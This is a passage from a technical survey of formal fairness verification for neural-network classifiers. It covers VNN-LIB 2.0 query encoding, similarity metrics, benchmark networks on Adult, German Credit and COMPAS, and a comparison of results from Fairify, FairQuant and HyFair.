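The bounds can also become loose. In the hiring network, the output of $h_2$ for a man is between 0 and 0.7 higher than for the matching woman. A verifier that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines loses part of this relation because it treats the two neurons separately. When the woman's sum is 0 and the man's is 0.7, the true difference is exactly 0.7, but the lines only bound it between about 0.06 and 0.89. In a deep network, these losses accumulate from layer to layer.

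### The query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Until recently, merging was also the only way to express a fairness query in the standard file format. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file describes one network with one input and one output, whose elements have names such as X0 and Y0, and it cannot name a second copy of the network. The format also has no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it.

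Benchmark makers worked around the format's limits by moving parts of the property into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe how the makers of LinearizeNN added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, because the permitted output range depends on the input. The makers of the power grid benchmark built sines and cosines into their networks because the format had no trigonometric functions.

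Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard came out in December 2025. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced support for several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, hidden layers and explicit number types. The following illustration expresses dependency fairness for the hiring network, omitting the version line that starts every file.

```
(declare-network f
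  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [3])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 1.0) (<= A[0] 5.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[2] 0.0) (<= A[2] 5.0)))

(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[2] C[2]))

(assert (== A[1] 0.0))
(assert (== C[1] 1.0))

(assert (or (and (> B[0] 0.0) (< D[0] 0.0))
            (and (< B[0] 0.0) (> D[0] 0.0))))
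```

Numbering starts at zero, so A[0] is the woman's interview score, A[1] her gender and A[2] her experience. C holds the same attributes for the man. The first two assertions limit her score and experience, and the next two give him the same values. The fifth and sixth set the genders, and the last requires opposite labels for the two people.

The equal-to line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the verifier can reuse one copy's bounds for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification drastically more efficient, but they give no measurements. An equal-to line can't refer to a declaration that has its own equal-to line, so in a query with five copies, the last four must all refer to the first.

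The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although rounding in the deployed program could change the result. If the author writes float32 instead, the answer must hold for 32-bit arithmetic. The query also allows fractional values, including a meaningless interview score of 1.5. The author can exclude these by adding an assertion that lists the permitted scores.

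Other versions of the property need only small changes. Raising the lower limit on A[0] to 4.0 gives a targeted query for high scorers. For ε-fairness with a tolerance of one year, these two lines replace the equality of A[2] and C[2]:

```
(assert (<= (- A[2] C[2]) 1.0))
(assert (<= (- C[2] A[2]) 1.0))
```

The man's experience then also needs limits of its own, because it no longer has to equal the woman's.

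VNN-COMP adopted the new format in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and verifiers could fall back on version 1.0 if they did not support something in version 2.0. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, two of these, monotonic ACAS Xu and isomorphic ACAS Xu, are relational, which would make them the first relational benchmarks without a version 1.0 alternative. Their makers' descriptions have not yet been published. The competition already had some relational properties, such as the requirement in NN4Sys that a larger input lead to a larger output.

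Monotonic ACAS Xu has 50 instances on 31 networks. A monotonicity query normally has almost the same structure as the fairness query above. It compares the outputs of two copies of a network whose inputs are the same except for one, which is larger in the second copy. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points on the six benchmarks in the extended track, so no verifier did better on either of the relational benchmarks. The file format is therefore no longer the reason the competition has no fairness benchmark. Size is hardly an obstacle either, since ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and the COMPAS networks used in fairness verification have six.

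### Measuring similarity

Dependency fairness recognises only exact matches, and ε-fairness sets a separate limit for each attribute. A distance can combine all the differences between two people into one number. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, verify a property of this kind:

$$d(x', x'') \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |f(x') - f(x'')| \le \delta$$

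Here $f$ is the network's numerical output, such as the probability of repaying a loan, and $\varepsilon$ limits the distance between two people rather than the difference in a single attribute. The tolerance $\delta$ avoids the problem of the chain of applicants because each small step may change the output by up to $\delta$, so people who are far apart can get very different results.

The property neither implies dependency fairness nor follows from it. With $\delta = 0.1$, a man with a probability of 0.49 and a matching woman with 0.51 satisfy the property, although a threshold of 0.5 gives them different labels. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, the labels agree and dependency fairness holds, but the difference of 0.4 violates the property. A bank that uses the probability to set interest rates would care more about this difference than about the label.

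Benussi and colleagues consider several distances. The simplest gives each attribute a weight $\theta_i$:

$$d(x', x'') = \Big( \sum_i \theta_i\, |x'_i - x''_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

If gender has a weight of zero, the distance between a man and a woman with otherwise identical attributes is zero. Attributes that correlate with gender can get low weights, so that differences in them add little to the distance.

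The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how attributes vary together. It uses a matrix $S$ with an entry for every pair of attributes:

$$d(x', x'') = \sqrt{(x' - x'')^T S\, (x' - x'')}$$

Suppose the attributes are age and experience, on comparable scales, and $S$ has 1 on its diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere. If one applicant is one unit older and has one unit more experience than another, the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. If the older applicant instead has one unit less experience, the distance is $\sqrt{3.6}$, or about 1.90. With $\varepsilon = 1$, only the first pair counts as similar. The distance largely disregards the additional experience that normally comes with age, which might be reasonable if the aim is to prevent age discrimination.

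The last distance that Benussi and colleagues examine is measured between numbers that a second neural network computes from each person's attributes. This distance can capture more complicated patterns but is harder to interpret.

To verify the property, Benussi and colleagues look for the largest difference in output between any two similar people:

$$\delta_{\max} = \max_{d(x', x'') \le \varepsilon} |f(x') - f(x'')|$$

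The method uses mixed-integer linear programming, which requires linear constraints. It therefore encloses curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, between chains of straight segments, and more segments give a closer fit. The Mahalanobis distance also needs a linear approximation, because its set of similar pairs is an ellipse or, with more attributes, an ellipsoid. The method encloses this set in a box aligned with the ellipsoid's axes. The box includes some pairs that are not similar, and with $n$ attributes the distance at a corner is $\sqrt{n}$ times the permitted maximum.

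The result is an upper bound on $\delta_{\max}$. If this bound is no greater than $\delta$, the property holds for every similar pair in the domain. If it is greater, the network may still be fair, because the pair that gives this bound may lie in the part of the box outside the ellipsoid.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express all these distances in principle. Its grammar includes multiplication, which the Mahalanobis distance requires, and a query can declare the second neural network alongside the classifier. But verifiers don't have to support every feature, and Roy and colleagues mention non-linear arithmetic as one that a verifier may leave out.

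LCIFR, a 2020 method by Ruoss and colleagues, defines similarity differently, using logical constraints. A constraint might count two people as similar if they match on every categorical attribute except possibly race and their numerical attributes differ by no more than stated amounts. People can read and dispute such a rule more easily than a matrix of learned numbers.

LCIFR trains an encoder, a network that places similar people close together in a new space. For a given person, it computes how far away any similar person can land, and a local robustness verifier then checks that the classifier's label stays the same within that distance. Robustness verifiers can therefore check fairness, but only for one person at a time. Benussi and colleagues correctly object that checking a finite list of people does not rule out unfairness to others. However, checking individuals has the advantage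 that a person close to the decision threshold can fail the check without forcing everyone else to have the same label.

None of these methods can show whether the chosen similarity measure is right. Benussi and colleagues say that a domain expert may provide it, but their experiments use distances learned from data. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced the general principle, hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose the distance and that the public could debate it.

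Learning the weights from data is more convenient, but it can't settle disagreements about what they should be. For example, experience may correlate with gender in the data because women more often take career breaks. A low weight for experience would protect women from the effects of those breaks, but an employer might reply that experience matters for the job. Dependency fairness also makes this choice, because it gives full weight to every difference in experience.

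### Group fairness as a probability query

Group fairness needs a different kind of query. Roy and colleagues define the answer to a VNN-LIB query by whether a suitable input exists, but an approval rate depends on how many people get each label. A common form of the requirement is

$$\frac{P(\text{positive label} \mid \text{man})}{P(\text{positive label} \mid \text{woman})} \ge 0.8$$

with the group that has the lower rate on top. The threshold of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. The network alone doesn't determine these probabilities. They also depend on a population model, which specifies how common each combination of attributes is.

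In the hiring example, if every combination of score and experience is equally common, the 22 men and 28 women who get the positive label give a ratio of 0.79. The network narrowly fails. Suppose instead that low scores are rare, with 5 per cent of applicants at each of the scores 1 and 2 and 30 per cent at each of the others. The rates of positive labels become 93.3 per cent for men and 98.3 per cent for women. The ratio rises to 0.95 and the network passes, although its weights have not changed.

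Two verifiers take such a population model as part of their input. FairSquare (Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2017) divides the inputs that lead to a positive label into boxes and adds up their probabilities. VeriFair (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) draws random people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and uses statistical bounds to decide when the sample is large enough. Its answer may be wrong, with a very small probability that the user sets in advance. Sampling makes it faster on large networks, but its guarantee is weaker than a proof. Both verifiers' results apply only to the modeled population, so a lender whose applicants change would have to repeat the check.

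Calculating a certified share requires a population model, but checking whether dependency fairness holds does not, since one unequally treated pair in the domain is enough to break the property. Kim and colleagues count every combination of attributes equally, but note that their method could use another distribution. In the hiring network, 80 per cent of pairs get equal treatment if all combinations are equally common, and 95 per cent if low scores are as rare as in the example above.

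## Which networks and which inputs a fairness test covers

Turning a fairness query into a test case requires a trained network and a decision about which people the query should cover. Kim and colleagues, among others, have reused the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan assembled to test Fairify.

### The set of 25 networks

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Where the networks came from |
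|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 18–300 | 88.2–89.6% | 7 from Kaggle, 1 from an earlier paper |
| German Credit | 5 | 9–124 | 69.3–75.3% | 3 from Kaggle, 2 from earlier papers |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 78.6–85.2% | 6 from Kaggle, 6 from earlier papers |

Biswas and Rajan found 16 of the 25 networks in Kaggle notebooks for the three datasets. Five more come from the work of Urban and colleagues on a verifier called Libra, and four from papers on fairness testing. Each dataset has one network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and one with five hidden layers and 124 neurons in total. All 25 networks are fully connected and use ReLUs.

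Biswas and Rajan give sizes from 10 to 318 neurons, but they count only hidden neurons for the five Libra networks and add inputs and outputs for the other 20. They also seem to swap the German Credit and Adult datasets. The German Credit totals exceed the number of hidden neurons by 14, which would fit Adult's 13 inputs and one output. Most of the Adult totals exceed it by 21, which would fit German Credit's 20 inputs and one output. The table above uses Kim and colleagues' count of hidden neurons.

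The same name can also refer to different networks in different papers. In *FairNNV*, Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) retrained nine designs from Biswas and Rajan's collection and renumbered some of them, so "AC-3" has 50 hidden neurons in the original collection and 200 in *FairNNV*. Even where the names and designs match, the weights differ, so a proof for one network doesn't apply to the other.

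### Libra's networks and planted bias

The five Libra networks have between 10 and 45 hidden neurons. Urban and colleagues trained the originals on a version of Adult that they had made fair for gender. They kept only the larger gender group, removed duplicate and contradictory records, and copied every remaining record with the gender changed, so records that differed only in gender had the same label. The copies in the set of 25 may have been trained differently, because the originals had 23 inputs and Kim and colleagues list 13 for every Adult network.

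Urban and colleagues also made test cases with planted bias, which Biswas and Rajan did not include. They first made German Credit fair for age. Then they randomly gave bad credit labels to people aged 60 or over who wanted to borrow more than €1,000, until 20 per cent of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and label. They trained eight networks on the fair data and eight on the biased data. For loans over €1,000, Libra found bias in a median of about 7 per cent of the input domain for the networks trained on fair data and 23 per cent for those trained on biased data.

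This design resembles SoundnessBench, whose makers hide counterexamples in advance, but it provides less precise answers to check a verifier against. Networks trained on fair data were not perfectly fair, so the makers know which group of networks should be less fair but not the correct figure for any one network.

### How representative the networks are

Programmers built most of these networks for their own purposes rather than to test a verifier, and in that sense Biswas and Rajan are right to call them real-world models. But a public notebook on a public dataset is usually an exercise, and there is no evidence that a bank has ever used one of these networks to make decisions.

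A bank might use a tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, instead of a neural network. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) notes that practitioners generally prefer tree ensembles for tabular data, and cites studies in which they outperform neural networks. The 25 networks are therefore a reasonable sample of what people train on these datasets for practice, but they don't represent deployed lending software well.

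A larger network doesn't necessarily make a fairness test more realistic. Kim and colleagues trained seven networks on COMPAS, with 24 to 10,000 hidden neurons. The smallest is right for 73.5 per cent of the test records and the largest for 72.5 per cent, so the larger one isn't needed to predict new arrests.

The input domain of these seven tests also seems to be tiny. Kim and colleagues report 12 counterexamples as 1.92 per cent of the domain and 17 as 2.72 per cent, which both imply a domain of 625 pairs. If that is right, running the network 1,250 times would settle each test without a verifier. The German Credit domain, by contrast, contains over 435 trillion individuals. The COMPAS networks are useful for measuring how well a verifier handles many neurons, but not how well it handles a large input domain.

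In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) tried fairness verification on three of the census tasks that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and studied a different property from dependency fairness.

### The whole box of attribute ranges

Fairness tests most often cover every combination of attribute values, though most of these combinations may describe people who could not exist.

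The Adult dataset records education twice, once as one of 16 categories and once as a number from 1 to 16 that stands for the same category. Biswas and Rajan's networks take both as inputs, and the input domain lets them vary independently. Only 16 of the 256 combinations are consistent, so the two entries contradict each other in about 94 per cent of the domain. A verifier could therefore prove fairness for half of the domain without covering a single possible person.

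Changing the protected attribute creates more inputs that describe impossible people. A query about sex in Adult changes the sex but not the household relationship, so it compares a husband with a female husband and a wife with a male wife. This affects a third of all pairs in the box, because "husband" and "wife" are two of the relationship attribute's six values. If the network accepts the husband and rejects the female husband, the counterexample proves that the sex input can change the output, although no real applicant matches the rejected input.

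One remedy is to add a rule that excludes female husbands and male wives. VNN-LIB could express such a rule easily, but none of the fairness tests described here includes one. Because both members of a pair must be valid, the rule would remove every pair with "husband" or "wife" from the query. A network could then reject every wife and accept every husband and still pass. To detect this bias, the query would have to change the relationship along with the sex, and compare husbands with wives. The query's author would then have to decide which attributes should change with sex, which is a small step towards the causal model that counterfactual fairness requires.

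A narrower box avoids some of these problems and is much easier to verify. Urban and colleagues restricted an Adult query step by step, first to people up to about 53, then to white people, private employees, single people and finally blue-collar workers. On a network with 1,280 hidden neurons, Libra completed nearly all of this last region in under eight minutes, but no part of the full box in 13 hours. The last region covers 0.009 per cent of the full box, which is a measure of its size and not of the number of people in it. In the COMPAS domain that Urban and colleagues used, for example, the region for white people is exactly one-sixth of the box because race has six categories, however many of the defendants were white.

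### Neighbourhoods of real records

Starting from real records avoids most of the impossible people. Tumlin and colleagues drew 100 random records for each of their nine networks. For each record they changed the protected attribute, and in some tests they also let the numerical attributes vary by up to ε. Their Verified Fairness score is the share of records that pass:

$$\mathrm{VF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i$$

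Here $F_i$ is 1 if the verifier proves that the label stays the same for record $i$, and 0 otherwise. A timeout therefore counts the same as a violation.

When only the protected attribute changes, the score can be computed by running the network twice per record, without a verifier. The nine networks scored between 74 and 89 per cent. With only 100 records, a score of 89 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

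Each of these scores is also oddly close to its network's accuracy, within five percentage points. One would expect this if the software compared the new label with the true label in the dataset, and so counted every misclassified record as unfair. The formula doesn't require that comparison, and the match may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the scores.

If the numerical attributes may also vary, the score has the same weakness as ε-fairness, because an applicant close to the threshold can fail the test when the network has no access to sex. The score would fall as ε grows, even for a network that treats men and women identically.

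A test region based on sampled records mainly misses people unlike those in the sample. For example, a test on German Credit's records doesn't cover applicants the bank turned away. Even in a real record, changing only the person's sex can produce a contradiction, such as a woman listed as a husband.

### A distribution over people

Wicker and colleagues object to checking the full box of inputs because it would require fair treatment of implausible applicants, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They also consider separate checks on individual records too weak, because later applicants will be different. They instead check an average over a population and over every other population close to it.

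The definition builds on the similarity distance $d$ from the previous section. For a person $x$, let $I(x)$ be the largest difference between the network's output for $x$ and its output for anyone within distance ε of $x$. If $P_0$ is the population that the data came from, distributional individual fairness requires

$$\sup_{P \in B_\gamma(P_0)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,I(x)\,] \le \delta$$

The set $B_\gamma(P_0)$ contains every population within a Wasserstein distance of γ from $P_0$. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average change in people's attributes that would turn one population into the other. With a sample of 1,000 people and γ = 0.1, an adversary could move everyone by 0.1, or move 100 people by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The property must hold for every population in the set, including the worst case.

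Finding the worst choice exactly is too hard, so Wicker and colleagues compute an upper bound. They place a box around each sampled person that contains everyone similar, enlarge it by the distance the person may move, and bound the network's output over the box. They then look for the way to divide the total movement among the sampled people that makes the average of these bounds largest.

The choice of γ is based on measured distances between the populations of different US states. The largest distances were about 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for health insurance coverage. A certificate for a network trained in California can then be expected to cover a state whose population is at distance γ from California's.

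An average can hide unfair treatment of individuals. For a network that predicts income, the strictest of Wicker and colleagues' training methods lowered the upper bound on the average to 0.042. That is compatible with perfect treatment of 95.8 per cent of people and the worst possible treatment of the other 4.2 per cent. The bound also comes from a sample of 1,000 people. At that size, their formula guarantees with 95 per cent probability only that the sampling error is at most about 0.043, which is as large as the bound. The real error is probably smaller.

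Useful bounds also required special training. When Wicker and colleagues removed gender from the inputs and trained the income network normally, the bound was 1.000, which guarantees nothing. The specially trained network with the bound of 0.042 classified 72.5 per cent of people correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent for the normally trained one.

### One network, several scores

Two researchers who use the same network and region may still report scores that measure different things. The hiring network is small enough for us to calculate all of these scores.

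FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' method, proves 18 of the 30 pairs fair in its first two splits. The first split adds 40 per cent to the certified share, and the second adds 20 per cent.

Further splits would certify as fair the four pairs with a score of 2 and at most three years of experience, because everyone in them gets the positive label. They would also certify the two pairs with a score of 1 and at least four years, because nobody in them does. The certified share would then reach 80 per cent, the true value. FairQuant could also prove that five of the remaining six pairs are unfair. The last would stay undecided because the man's output is exactly zero, and the method treats an output as negative only if it is below zero.

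| Score | Value for the hiring network |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | unfair |
| Share of parts decided, with one part for each interview score | 100% |
| Share of those parts proved fair | 60% |
| Certified share after two splits | 60% |
| Certified share after enough splits | 80% |
| Expected share of fair records in a sample, if low scores are rare | 95% |
| Pairs with different labels, whole numbers only | 20% |
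| Pairs with different labels, by area | 15.6% |

The 95 per cent assumes the same population as in the previous section. In the last row, score and experience can take any value within their ranges, so the domain is a rectangle with an area of 4 × 5 = 20. The pairs with different labels fill an area of 3.125.

Fairify divides the German Credit domain into 201 parts. Biswas and Rajan call the share of parts it decides "coverage", which measures the verifier's progress, not fairness. Coverage was 100 per cent on both GC3 and GC4, two networks with about ten hidden neurons each. On GC3, Fairify found a counterexample in 195 parts and proved the other six fair. On GC4, it found a counterexample in two parts and proved the other 199 fair.

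One counterexample makes a whole part count as SAT, even if the network treats almost everyone in it fairly. Kim and colleagues reran Fairify on GC3 with age as the protected attribute, and it again proved only six of the 201 parts fair, or 3 per cent. FairQuant certified 58.4 per cent of the domain for the same network and attribute. Both figures are lower limits on the share of people whom the network treats fairly, so they are compatible.

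The share proved unfair would set an upper limit on the share treated fairly, but FairQuant reports it as zero for all 25 networks. A region counts as proved unfair only if the network treats everyone in it unfairly. For GC3, the true share treated fairly could therefore be anywhere from 58.4 to almost 100 per cent. A low certified share may result from an unfair network or from loose bounds, and it is impossible to tell which from the share alone.

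Counts of counterexamples are even harder to interpret. Fairify finds at most one in each part of the domain. FairQuant starts looking for them after it has split a region 15 times, tries up to ten pairs, and abandons the region as soon as it finds a violation. The total is therefore roughly the number of small regions where the method found a violation, and it depends on how finely the method was set to divide the domain.

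### Counting and measuring violations directly

Some researchers estimate the number of violations instead of proving fairness region by region. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) does this for binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or 1. Such a network can be written exactly as a logical formula over true-or-false variables. A program called a model counter estimates how many assignments make the formula true, without listing them.

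Baluta and colleagues encoded the attributes in the Adult dataset as 66 binary features, which allow $2^{66}$ inputs, or about 74 quintillion. Race has five categories and takes three bits, so three of the eight possible codes have no meaning, and the query excludes them. The query still allows inputs that describe a person as both female and a husband.

For each of four networks and three attributes (sex, race and marital status), one study measured how often changing the attribute would raise, lower or not affect the predicted income. This shows the direction of the bias, which is not part of the definition of dependency fairness. In the network with the fewest layers (one layer of 100 neurons), a change from female to male raised the prediction for 9.1 per cent of inputs and lowered it for 2.1 per cent. In the network with the most layers, it raised the prediction for 5.8 per cent and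 lowered it for 10.2 per cent. Networks trained on the same data can therefore favour opposite sexes, at least when every combination of attributes counts equally.

The counts are estimates. With the settings Baluta and colleagues used, the model counter guarantees that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80 per cent. The three percentages for one network and attribute therefore don't always add up to 100, and in one case they total 103. The actual error seems to be much smaller than the guarantee allows, since stricter settings changed the counts by at most about 10 per cent.

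*NPAQ Benchmarks*, by Baluta, Shen and colleagues, describes the formulas from this work that the team submitted to the 2020 model-counting competition. They include fairness formulas for the Adult dataset, as well as formulas for robustness and for hidden triggers planted in a network. Fairness has therefore already appeared in a solver competition, although the competitors were model counters, not neural network verifiers.

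For ordinary ReLU networks, the equivalent of counting is measuring volume. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models Using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the regions of the input domain where each of two groups gets the positive label. The volumetric symmetric difference is the volume of the inputs where one group gets that label and the other doesn't, such as the area of 3.125 for the hiring network. The full version of the paper (2022) calls a network provably fair if this volume is below a chosen threshold. An auditor can calculate it without data about applicants, which helps when a company keeps its data confidential.

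A second measure weights each point by how common such people are, which gives the share of people affected. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues suggest using the volume instead when the population's distribution is unknown. They compared the two measures on networks trained on the Adult dataset with several methods meant to reduce bias. In 11 of 16 trials, the network with the lowest volume also affected the smallest share of people. In the other five, an auditor without population data would have chosen a different network from an auditor who had it.

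Zhao and colleagues measure the share of inputs with fair treatment for tree ensembles. They can give both an upper and a lower limit because a tree ensemble divides the domain into a finite number of boxes and gives the same output throughout each box. They count only predictions above a set level of confidence, since organisations often refer uncertain cases to a person. Leaving out uncertain predictions avoids the difficulty that ε-fairness has with applicants close to a threshold, but it changes the denominator again, so the result can't be compared directly with a share of the whole domain.

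## What verifiers have found on the fairness test cases

Verifiers have found violations of dependency fairness in all 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan collected. They have also proved parts of the input domains fair, but the size of these parts depends on the verifier and its settings as well as on the network.

### Fairify's verdicts

Biswas and Rajan gave Fairify 30 minutes for each network. It checks the parts of the input domain in random order. For each part, it looks for neurons that it can safely remove by calculating the range of the sum entering each neuron. If the range doesn't show whether a neuron can be removed, the solver, Z3, checks that neuron. Z3 then has 100 seconds to answer the fairness query for the smaller network.

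If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, removes some of the neurons that stayed inactive on all of them, and gives Z3 another 100 seconds. Other inputs might activate the removed neurons, so an answer from this second attempt strictly applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy the reduced networks, which would mean using a different network for each part of the domain. The second attempt hardly affects the results, since it settled only 48 of the 2,886 parts that Fairify decided. Each network that Fairify reported as unfair has more parts with counterexamples than parts settled by the second attempt, so at least one of its counterexamples came from the first attempt.

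Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 networks, left six undecided and certified none. One counterexample is enough to show a violation (SAT), but certifying a network (UNSAT) requires a proof for every part of its input domain. The Adult networks have 16,000 parts each, and Fairify never decided more than 4.63 per cent of them. A part takes 200 seconds if both attempts fail, so 30 minutes is enough for only nine parts. This happened with AC11, where Fairify tried nine parts and decided none. Trying all 16,000 at that rate would take 37 days. AC9, with only 12 hidden neurons, took 2.4 seconds per part, so its whole domain would take about 11 hours.

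Removing neurons accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, Z3 decided only one network, AC6, within a 30-hour limit, and dividing the domain into parts did not help. The first attempt removed between 11 and 96 per cent of the neurons on average, depending on the network.

Biswas and Rajan then reran Fairify on the six undecided networks, allowing an hour for each, using smaller parts and doubling the time limit for each attempt. Fairify found violations in three more networks (BM8, AC4 and AC12), while GC5, AC7 and AC11 remained undecided.

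Biswas and Rajan also tested each network with two ε-fairness queries and two targeted ones. One ε-fairness query compared people of different races whatever their marital status, and one targeted query covered only people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Fairify found a counterexample for 86 of the 100 combinations of network and query and left the other 14 undecided. It never certified a network, even on a restricted population. But the counterexamples may describe unlikely people. One that Biswas and Rajan print in full is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

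### How much of the domain FairQuant proved fair

FairQuant uses bounds instead of an exact solver and, unlike Fairify, divides the input space as it runs rather than in advance. When it has to split a region, it picks the attribute with the largest estimated effect on the output, calculated as the steepest possible slope times the width of the attribute's range. In the hiring network, this gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits the score first.

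Kim and colleagues ran both verifiers on the 25 networks and on their own seven COMPAS networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. The table gives the range of certified shares for each dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant, median | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 1.0–77.3% | 83.7–96.4% | 93.8% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German Credit | 5 | 0–99.0% | 32.7–99.8% | 58.4% | 0.3–32 seconds |
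| Adult | 12 | 0–0.6% | 19.1–91.1% | 62.7% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 7 | 0–80.0% | 97.3–98.2% | 97.8% | 0.01–101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks and Fairify for 20. The 32 include GC5, AC7 and AC11, which Fairify had failed to decide in an hour. However, the queries differed. Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant with age as the protected attribute for German Credit and gender for Adult, while Biswas and Rajan had reported Fairify's results for sex and race.

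A verifier can reach the same verdict on two networks but certify very different shares of their input domains. FairQuant certified 99.8 per cent of the domain for GC5 and found nine counterexamples. For AC5, it certified 19.1 per cent and found 71,012 counterexamples, each in a different region.

A high certified share doesn't necessarily mean that a network is good, because a network that gives almost everyone the same label has few opportunities to treat matching people differently. GC5, a German Credit network, is right less often than a bank that approves everyone. GC4, with a certified share of 99.7 per cent, is right for 70.7 per cent of the records, barely more than such a bank. The other three German Credit networks are more accurate, and their shares are between 32.7 and 58.4 per cent.

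An accurate network can still have a high certified share, however. AC1 and AC6 each have 24 hidden neurons in two layers and are about 85 per cent accurate. FairQuant certified 90.7 per cent of the domain for AC1 and 58.8 per cent for AC6. It also found five times as many counterexamples for AC6.

Some of the shares are low because FairQuant is set to split a region at most 20 times and to stop analysing any region where it finds a counterexample. It never used more than eight of the 30 minutes allowed, and Kim and colleagues expect better results if it splits further. Using more computing time for further splits would therefore probably raise the 19.1 per cent for AC5.

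Kim and colleagues also merged two copies of a network and gave the result to α,β-CROWN, the leading robustness verifier. It found counterexamples within seconds and stopped without measuring how much of the domain was fair. Biswas and Rajan had tried several other robustness verifiers through DNNV, a shared interface, but these accepted only queries about a single input.

The 25 networks are now too easy if a verifier only has to decide whether each one is fair. All 25 are unfair, so they can't be used to test whether a verifier can prove a whole network fair. A benchmark maker could fix this by adding networks whose weights on the protected attribute are all zero. These networks are fair by construction, so the correct answer would be UNSAT.

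Earlier fairness verifiers were slower. According to Kim and colleagues, Libra needs several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on several processors. DeepGemini, which uses the robustness verifier Marabou, performs better than Libra, but its experiments only cover networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons. CertiFair, by Khedr and Shoukry, checks a different property, which uses a distance to define which people are similar.

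### One profile, many scores

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called HyFair to measure how much a network's score varies between two matching people. A counterexample shows only that the two get different labels. HyFair writes two copies of a network as a mixed-integer linear program and looks for the pair of matching people with the largest difference in score. A difference above 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a violation.

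HyFair then looks for the profile whose score varies most. For each profile, it runs the network on every value of the protected attributes, keeping the other attributes fixed, and counts how many score bands the results fall into. With bands 0.05 wide, the maximum is 20. It moves from one profile to the next by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse profile so that it doesn't get stuck.

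Akash and colleagues compared HyFair's solver with Fairify on 20 of Biswas and Rajan's networks, averaging the results of ten runs. HyFair found more violations on 17 of the 20 networks, and Fairify found none on five of them. On AC2, HyFair found 18.6 violations, compared with 0.6 for Fairify, and took 2.7 seconds to find the first, compared with 75.2 seconds for Fairify.

HyFair and Fairify may have been used to search for different kinds of violation. Akash and colleagues say they took their 0.05 threshold from Fairify, but the query Biswas and Rajan published has no such threshold and requires opposite labels. Scores of 0.70 and 0.80 would count as a violation for HyFair but not under that query. Some of HyFair's advantage may therefore come from an easier task.

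In the longer search, the scores for a single AC2 profile fell into as many as 19 bands, though this happened in only about four of 2,245 violations. On six other Adult networks, the scores for some profile covered all 20 bands. Akash and colleagues describe such treatment as highly arbitrary, but age may explain it. Sex and race have only ten combinations in the Adult networks, too few to account for 19 or 20 bands, so people with the same profile must also differ in something else, most likely age. Income tends to rise with age, and a score that rose steadily from 0 to 1 as people got older would pass through every band. Such a score would not be arbitrary, though it would still violate dependency fairness if age is protected.

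Akash and colleagues also state that HyFair certified two networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair, but their own results contradict this for BM7. The most varied profile that Fairify found there in each run had scores in 5.2 bands on average. Scores in five bands must differ by more than 0.15, three times the permitted difference. FairQuant also found 7,017 pairs with opposite labels there. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point and may not guarantee fairness, so the two certificates are best read as records of searches that found no violations.

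### Comparing the experiments

Three teams have run Fairify on the same networks, and comparing their results shows how much the test conditions affect them. The first two columns of figures give the number of parts of the domain where Fairify found a counterexample in 30 minutes. The last column gives the average number of violations per run.

| Network | Biswas and Rajan | Kim and colleagues | Akash and colleagues |
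|---|---|---|---|
| BM3 | 27 | 27 | 4.4 |
| BM5 | 114 | 114 | 13.8 |
| BM6 | 156 | 155 | 17.2 |
| BM7 | 62 | 57 | 8.4 |
| AC2 | 4 | 9 | 0.6 |
| AC9 | 399 | 126 | 12.8 |

The first two teams both used age as the protected attribute for Bank Marketing, and their counts are almost identical. BM6 also took about 12 minutes in both experiments, so the difference between their computers had little effect. The counts differ much more on Adult, where one team tested race and the other tested gender.

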